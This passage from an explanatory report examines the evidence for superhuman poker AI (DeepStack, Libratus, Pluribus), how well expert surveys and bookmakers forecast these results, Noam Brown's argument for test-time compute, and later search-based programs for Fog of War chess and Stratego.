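The organizers seem to have used a much weaker standard for significance in 2017. According to Card Player's *Poker Bot Doubles Lead In Historic Match Against Top Human Players*, they counted each pair of mirrored hands as one observation and required a lead of only one standard deviation. If the two sides were equally good, one would lead by at least that much about a third of the time. The humans' win in 2015 would have met this standard easily, and Libratus's win met both standards.

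### The opponents and their incentives

Brown and Sandholm object that DeepStack's opponents were not HUNL specialists. The prizes were also small, and a player who fell behind early had little reason to continue. Some of the opponents played very poorly. By the AIVAT estimate, Sethi and Dmit each lost about 1,000 mbb/g, more than the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020), Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues found that many of DeepStack's opponents played far from what professionals consider sound strategy.

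The average of 486 mbb/g is therefore a poor guide to how DeepStack would do against the best players. The results of the top six finishers are a better one. They lost between 70 and 212 mbb/g, similar to Libratus's margin against specialists, and five of the six losses were statistically significant. But these six were singled out because they did best, so some of them probably owe their place to luck that AIVAT could not remove. DeepStack never played a long match against leading HUNL players.

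Libratus's opponents were stronger than DeepStack's, but there were only four of them. The p-value accounts for luck in the hands they played, but not for how other specialists would have done. Polk and Li, who had won the most chips from Claudico, did not take part. In a ranking Polk published in 2015, he put himself first, Kim second and Li third. All four of Libratus's opponents lost, so its win did not depend on one weak player, and the choice of opponents matters less than it would have otherwise.

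Brown and Sandholm call Libratus's win by 147 mbb/g over 120,000 hands a massive victory. Leading humans have beaten each other by similar margins in challenge matches of 15,000 hands. Kim beat another specialist by 139 mbb/g, and Polk beat one by 247 mbb/g. The standard error over so few hands would be more than 100 mbb/g, so these margins are much less certain than Libratus's.

Both sides also adapted during the match, so the hands were not strictly independent. Libratus added new bet sizes overnight, and the humans looked for weaknesses. "I'm playing nothing like I normally do, I'm trying to beat the bot," Les told Card Player on the second day. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge the problem and offer their confidence figures only as a guide to the variance. The result would lose significance at the 95 percent level only if the true standard error were at least about 75 mbb/g, almost twice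 the estimate. Adaptation also makes the 147 mbb/g harder to interpret, since it is an average over slightly different versions of Libratus.

The professionals split $200,000, and those who lost less received a larger share, which gave each of them a reason to play well. But the total was the same however the group did against Libratus. They also played two tables at once for about eight hours a day, which is tiring for people but not for a program.

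### Who was first

DeepStack finished its matches on December 12, 2016, a month before Libratus started. Moravčík and colleagues published their paper in *Science* on March 2, 2017, and Brown and Sandholm published theirs online in the same journal on December 17. Zhu's *Libratus: the world's best poker player* (2018) calls Libratus the first program to beat professionals at HUNL. That is wrong unless "professionals" means leading specialists. DeepStack was the first to beat professional players by a statistically significant margin, and Libratus was the first to beat top HUNL specialists. Each group acknowledges that the other independently developed its method of solving subgames during play.

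### Searching for weaknesses with local best response

Human opponents may miss weaknesses that a program with full access to a strategy would find. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a simple test of this kind, called local best response. The tester knows the probabilities with which the program acts but not its cards. After each action, it uses Bayes' rule to update the program's range. It then chooses its own action as if nobody would bet again afterwards. Compared with folding, a call is worth

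w · P − (1 − w) · c,

where w is the chance of winning at the end of the hand, P is the pot and c is the cost of calling. A raise of b chips more than the call is worth

f · P + (1 − f) · [w′ · (P + b) − (1 − w′) · (c + b)],

where f is the chance that the program folds and w′ is the chance of winning if it doesn't.

The tester plays legal poker, so on average it cannot win more than a worst-case opponent would, and its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. In the tests that Moravčík and colleagues report, it beat three strong abstraction-based programs from the annual computer competition, winning up to 3,302 mbb/g from Act1, 4,020 from Slumbot and 4,675 from Hyperborean. A program that folded every hand would have lost far less. Against DeepStack, the tester lost at least 383 mbb/g in each of four settings, including one that allowed 56 bet sizes on the flop, where DeepStack relies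 most on its networks.

The bound can be very loose. A program that always calls is exploitable by about 50,000 mbb/g, but Lisý and Bowling found that local best response wins nothing from it when restricted to folding and calling. With larger bets in the last two rounds, it wins about 49,000 mbb/g. Moravčík and colleagues also tested a program that distinguished all cards but allowed only pot-sized and all-in bets. Local best response lost 536 mbb/g to this program when it used the same bet sizes, but won 2,403 mbb/g when it could choose among 56. It found no weakness in DeepStack in the settings tried, which is strong evidence that DeepStack improved on the older programs, though an opponent that plans further ahead might still find one.

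### Matches between programs

Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus against their own Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 computer competition. With only the blueprint, Libratus lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/g. When it solved subgames but used only bet sizes from its opponent's abstraction, it won by 59 ± 28. With the full method from the human match, it won by 63 ± 28. Most of the gain therefore came from solving subgames, and very little from choosing bets that the opponent would have to round. For comparison, Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the competition by 12 ± 10 and 24 ± 20 mbb/g.

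Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack never showed an advantage over the best earlier programs in direct play. Zarick and colleagues, who included Brown, later tested this with their reimplementation of DeepStack. Its main networks had lower errors than the originals, and local best response could not beat it either. But it lost to a newer version of Slumbot by 63 ± 40 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. The 40 is one standard error, so the loss is about 1.6 standard errors from zero and is not significant at the 95 percent level. If the loss was real, the reimplementation had a weakness that local best response had missed, because an equilibrium strategy would at least break even.

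Zarick and colleagues then built Supremus, an improved program with more bet sizes, a faster version of CFR and much more training data, including five times as many flop situations. Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 ± 44 mbb/g, a margin of about four standard errors. DeepStack's basic design could therefore produce a very strong player, but the version that played the professionals could probably have been much stronger.

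### Released data and later programs

Moravčík and colleagues released pseudocode and the complete hand histories of DeepStack's matches against humans and local best response. Zarick and colleagues used the hand histories to check that their reimplementation made similar opening decisions. The DeepStack paper did not explain how the program grouped river hands when it solved from the turn, so the reimplementation used a river network instead. This difference is one reason to be cautious about treating the reimplementation's loss as DeepStack's.

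Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for Libratus but withheld the program. They argued that the risk of releasing it outweighed the benefits because people play HUNL for money. They had also licensed the technology exclusively to Strategic Machine, a company in which they had a stake. Other researchers can request more data from them but cannot run new tests on Libratus.

Later programs provide some independent support for the general approach. ReBeL, which combines self-play learning with search, played against Dong Kim. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) reports superhuman performance in heads-up no-limit hold'em with far less expert knowledge than any earlier program. Student of Games, a 2023 program that also plays chess and Go, beat Slumbot.

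## Forecasts before the matches and what came after them

### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, a few months before DeepStack's first match, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. One was to "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker", the best-known series of poker tournaments. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 researchers replied, 21 percent of those contacted. Each received a few milestones at random, and 37 answered the poker question. They were asked when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

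AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) used two wordings. Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, and their median answers for poker were 1, 3 and 5.5 years. The others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their medians were 70, 90 and 99 percent. So the first group was 90 percent confident that the task would be feasible by the end of 2021, while the second was that confident only for 2036.

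A researcher with a settled view would give consistent answers to both questions. Different people answered each version, probably fewer than 20 in each group, so part of the gap may be chance. But AI Impacts found that asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for most of the tasks. The choice of dates may have contributed, since the earliest was ten years away and the other group thought poker would probably take three. The median probabilities for poker were also the same as those for beating the best players at the video game StarCraft 2, although the respondents who gave years expected StarCraft to take two years longer. Round numbers such as 70 and 90 percent may be a poor guide to how people would rank two tasks.

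The forecast date also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves over both wordings, which put the 50 percent point 3.6 years away, in early 2020. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reanalysed the same survey using the median of the curves' parameters and got mid-2021. The median answer of the people who gave years was mid-2019. The three dates span about two years, which is a large difference for a forecast of three to five years.

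### Why a heads-up win did not settle the question

Libratus won in January 2017, before the respondents who gave years expected AI to have even a 10 percent chance of winning the World Series. But the World Series main event is a tournament for thousands of players, who start at full tables of about nine. Stacks carry over from hand to hand, the blinds increase, and prizes depend on the order in which players go out. DeepStack and Libratus played one opponent at a time, with stacks reset after every hand.

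The case for playing an equilibrium strategy is also weaker with three or more players, because such a strategy no longer guarantees at least breaking even. It can lose even if everyone else also plays an equilibrium strategy. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player picks a point from a different one, the points will probably not be evenly spaced.

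The milestone is also vague about how well a program has to play. Luck strongly affects a single tournament, and the amateur Chris Moneymaker won the main event in 2003. A sensible reading is that the program should play at least as well as the best professionals against several opponents.

### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, met most of that standard in 2019. It played six-player no-limit hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds, again reset after every hand. Like Libratus, it started from a blueprint computed with Monte Carlo CFR. It used the blueprint for most decisions in the first betting round and searched for a better strategy during play in later rounds.

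Libratus solved its subgames to the end of the hand, which would have taken far too long with six players. Pluribus usually looked only a few moves ahead. At the depth limit, it let each remaining player choose to play the rest of the hand with the blueprint or with one of three variants, which folded more often, called more often or raised more often. This served the same purpose as DeepStack's value networks. A strategy that works only if the opponents stick to the blueprint does badly in this search, because the simulated opponents can switch to a strategy that beats it.

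Computing Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours. Brown and Sandholm estimate that this would cost about $144 at cloud prices. Libratus's blueprints took about 240 times as many core-hours. During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors and took about 20 seconds per hand.

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time. It won an estimated 48 mbb/g by AIVAT, with a standard error of 25, which puts the result 1.9 standard errors from zero. Brown and Sandholm call this significant on a one-sided test, but it would narrowly miss the 95 percent level on a two-sided one, as the humans' win over Claudico did. In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, the winner of the 2000 World Series main event, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Pluribus won 32 mbb/g with a standard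 error of 15. If the two results are treated as independent, together they are about 2.9 standard errors from zero, so luck is unlikely to explain both.

Nobody entered Pluribus in a tournament, and it had not played at nine-player tables or with changing stacks. But the survey question was only whether a leading lab could build such a program within a year, and after Pluribus that seems likely. Zhang and colleagues count the milestone as met in July 2019, three years after the survey, which was the median answer among respondents who gave years.

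### How good the survey's forecasts were

A scoring of the survey from February 2023 used the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

over all forecasts, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21 over the 32 tasks. Ten tasks counted as achieved, and their forecasts implied about nine.

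The scoring used only the answers given in years. It allowed a year for a lab to carry out a feasible task, so it was based on what respondents had expected within 5.5 years. It then rounded most forecasts down. For example, a task with a 10 percent chance after three years and a 50 percent chance after ten counted as a 10 percent forecast, although a straight line between the two points gives about 24 percent at 5.5 years. After rounding, 24 tasks had a forecast of 10 percent, seven had 50 percent, and only poker had 90 percent.

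Poker therefore added (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total before averaging. If Pluribus had not counted, poker would have added 0.81, and the average would have been 0.24 instead of 0.21. Several other tasks also required a judgment about whether AI had achieved them, and labs may have had successes they didn't publish.

A forecaster who gave each of the 32 tasks a 31 percent chance (10 in 32) would have scored about 0.21, as the researchers did, so their rounded forecasts show little ability to tell which tasks would come first. But nobody could have known that rate in advance, so the researchers deserve credit for getting the overall pace about right. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if all their forecasts had been 1.5 times longer, and to 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times shorter.

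Zhang and colleagues reached a different total, counting only two milestones from the 2016 survey, poker and the Atari video games, as achieved by January 2022. The expected number was 3.9, but their interval for the forecast ran from one to seven, so a count of two did not clearly contradict it.

Later surveys give more reason to doubt that the researchers knew much about poker. In 2022, a new panel answered the same questions, and its median forecast for the World Series was 2027. The writer Scott Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that all three judges he cites agreed that Pluribus had met this milestone in 2019. The earlier survey had put the task three years away, and the 2022 survey put it five years away, three years after a program had done it. Some respondents may have assumed that the task had not been achieved because the survey asked about it. But the 2022 panel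 also predicted that five tasks would take four to ten years, and ChatGPT accomplished them about three months later.

Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a delay that sounds reasonable for how hard the task seems, whatever the year. A panel that always says "a few years" will look prescient when the event happens to come a few years later. The October 2023 survey asked about poker again. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents placed it among the tasks they expected AI to master soonest, but still in the future. Among those who gave years, the expected date had moved by about one year since 2022, well within the margin of error.

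### The odds against Libratus

Bookmakers were more sceptical than the researchers, though the two groups were forecasting different events. When Libratus's match began, international betting sites offered odds of between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 against it, Sandholm told Spice. Bets at those odds break even if the program wins between one time in six and one time in five, which implies a 17 to 20 percent chance. The bookmakers' own estimate was probably a little lower, because they usually offer slightly worse odds than they think fair.

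Sandholm had believed that no program would beat professionals at six-player poker in his lifetime, but Pluribus did so two and a half years after Libratus's match.

The main evidence for the bookmakers' view was Claudico's loss less than two years earlier. Its successor, Libratus, had to play about 90 mbb/g better just to break even against similar opponents.

Some evidence favored Libratus. Programs by Brown and Sandholm had won the last two annual computer competitions, and Spice describes Libratus as two generations ahead of Claudico. The wins were weak evidence because the opponents were other abstraction-based programs, but the methods were more informative. Safe subgame solving dated from 2014, and Claudico had seemed strongest on the river, where it already computed its strategy during play. Extending that computation to the turn and to every unexpected bet was an obvious way to address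 Claudico's worst mistakes. The Alberta group also put its DeepStack paper online a few days before Libratus began its match. Someone who had followed this research closely could reasonably have given Libratus an even chance or better.

One match is a poor test of a forecaster, since events with a 20 percent chance happen one time in five. If a bookmaker gave the program a 20 percent chance and a researcher gave it 50 percent, a win for the program was 2.5 times as likely on the researcher's forecast (0.5 / 0.2). After a win, someone who had trusted the two equally should give the researcher about a 71 percent chance of having had the better estimate. That is a modest shift from 50 percent, and it would take several similar surprises to show that bookmakers systematically underrated poker programs.

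### Computing during play instead of training longer

Brown later drew a lesson about language models from these matches. He joined OpenAI and worked on o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) recalls that the annual computer poker competition had turned into a contest of scaling up models. He sees a parallel in language models, where training costs grew rapidly while an answer without reasoning cost less than a penny. He had already made this comparison in an interview with Imbue (2023), before OpenAI released o1, noting that researchers were scaling up training but leaving the cost of each answer fixed.

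In a talk at the TED AI conference in October 2024, Noam Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer.

The published experiments support the direction of this claim better than its size. Solving subgames turned Libratus's near-tie with Baby Tartanian8 into a clear win, but that result doesn't show how much extra training would have had the same effect. In the test game where Brown and Sandholm varied the size of the blueprint, the finest was only 150 times as large as the coarsest. Any figure of 100,000 based on such experiments is a long extrapolation, and it assumes that larger blueprints keep improving at a predictable rate, which is not guaranteed.

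*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* offers a more direct comparison. Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos built a program called Modicum with 700 core-hours of computation, against 2 million for Baby Tartanian8. Modicum's blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 57 ± 13 mbb/g. With search during play, which took about 20 seconds a hand on a four-core processor, Modicum won by 6 ± 5 mbb/g. Search therefore made up for nearly 3,000 times less computation beforehand. That factor is about 35 times smaller than Brown's figure, and it measures computing time, whereas he also referred to model size.

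Solving during play reduces the training needed, but it also adds computation to every decision. Libratus's nested solving took about 12.5 core-hours a hand, which is worthwhile for a match of a few weeks. For a system that answers billions of questions, extra training can take less computation overall because it is done once and used for every answer.

Language models are like poker programs in that a fixed model can give better answers if it computes for longer, but the computation is very different. A poker program knows the rules exactly, can calculate the payoff of every final position, and runs an algorithm that provably approaches an equilibrium of the subgame it has set up. A language model usually reasons by writing text, and a longer chain of reasoning is not guaranteed to be better. Even in poker, more computing can make play worse if the program solves the wrong problem, as happened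 with unsafe solving.

Poker therefore gave Brown a good reason to try the idea on language models, but only experiments with those models could show whether it worked. By 2026, their performance increasingly depended on how much computing they used to answer, according to Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. He proposes that evaluators plot performance against the amount of computing used, because a single score doesn't show this dependence.

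### Fog of War chess and Stratego

Search during play has also worked in games with much more hidden information than poker. DeepStack and Libratus could consider every pair of private cards a player might hold. That approach fails in Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares these can move to. Millions of positions can fit what a player has seen, and in each one the opponent has a different set of possibilities to consider.

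Brian Hu Zhang and Sandholm addressed this in 2025 with a program called Obscuro. It samples possible positions and builds a small subgame around them, leaving out positions that matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player thinks the other knows. It then solves the subgame with a form of CFR, using the ordinary chess program Stockfish to evaluate positions at the depth limit. Obscuro beat the top-rated human player 16 to 4 in a 20-game match. Ignoring draws, a player no stronger than its opponent would score at least that well in about one of every 170 such matches.

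Stratego involves even more hidden information, since each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of about 10^33 possible setups. In 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the level of human experts, though not of the very best players, without searching during play. In late 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced Ataraxos, which cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It won 15 games, drew four and lost one against Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful Stratego players in history.

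Ataraxos has less in common with the poker programs than Obscuro does. It learns its strategy by reinforcement learning rather than CFR. A neural network plays against itself and shifts towards moves that led to better results. During a game, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out possible continuations, and adjusts its strategy for the current move. Like Libratus, it improves a precomputed strategy during play, but it does not solve a subgame containing every possible holding.
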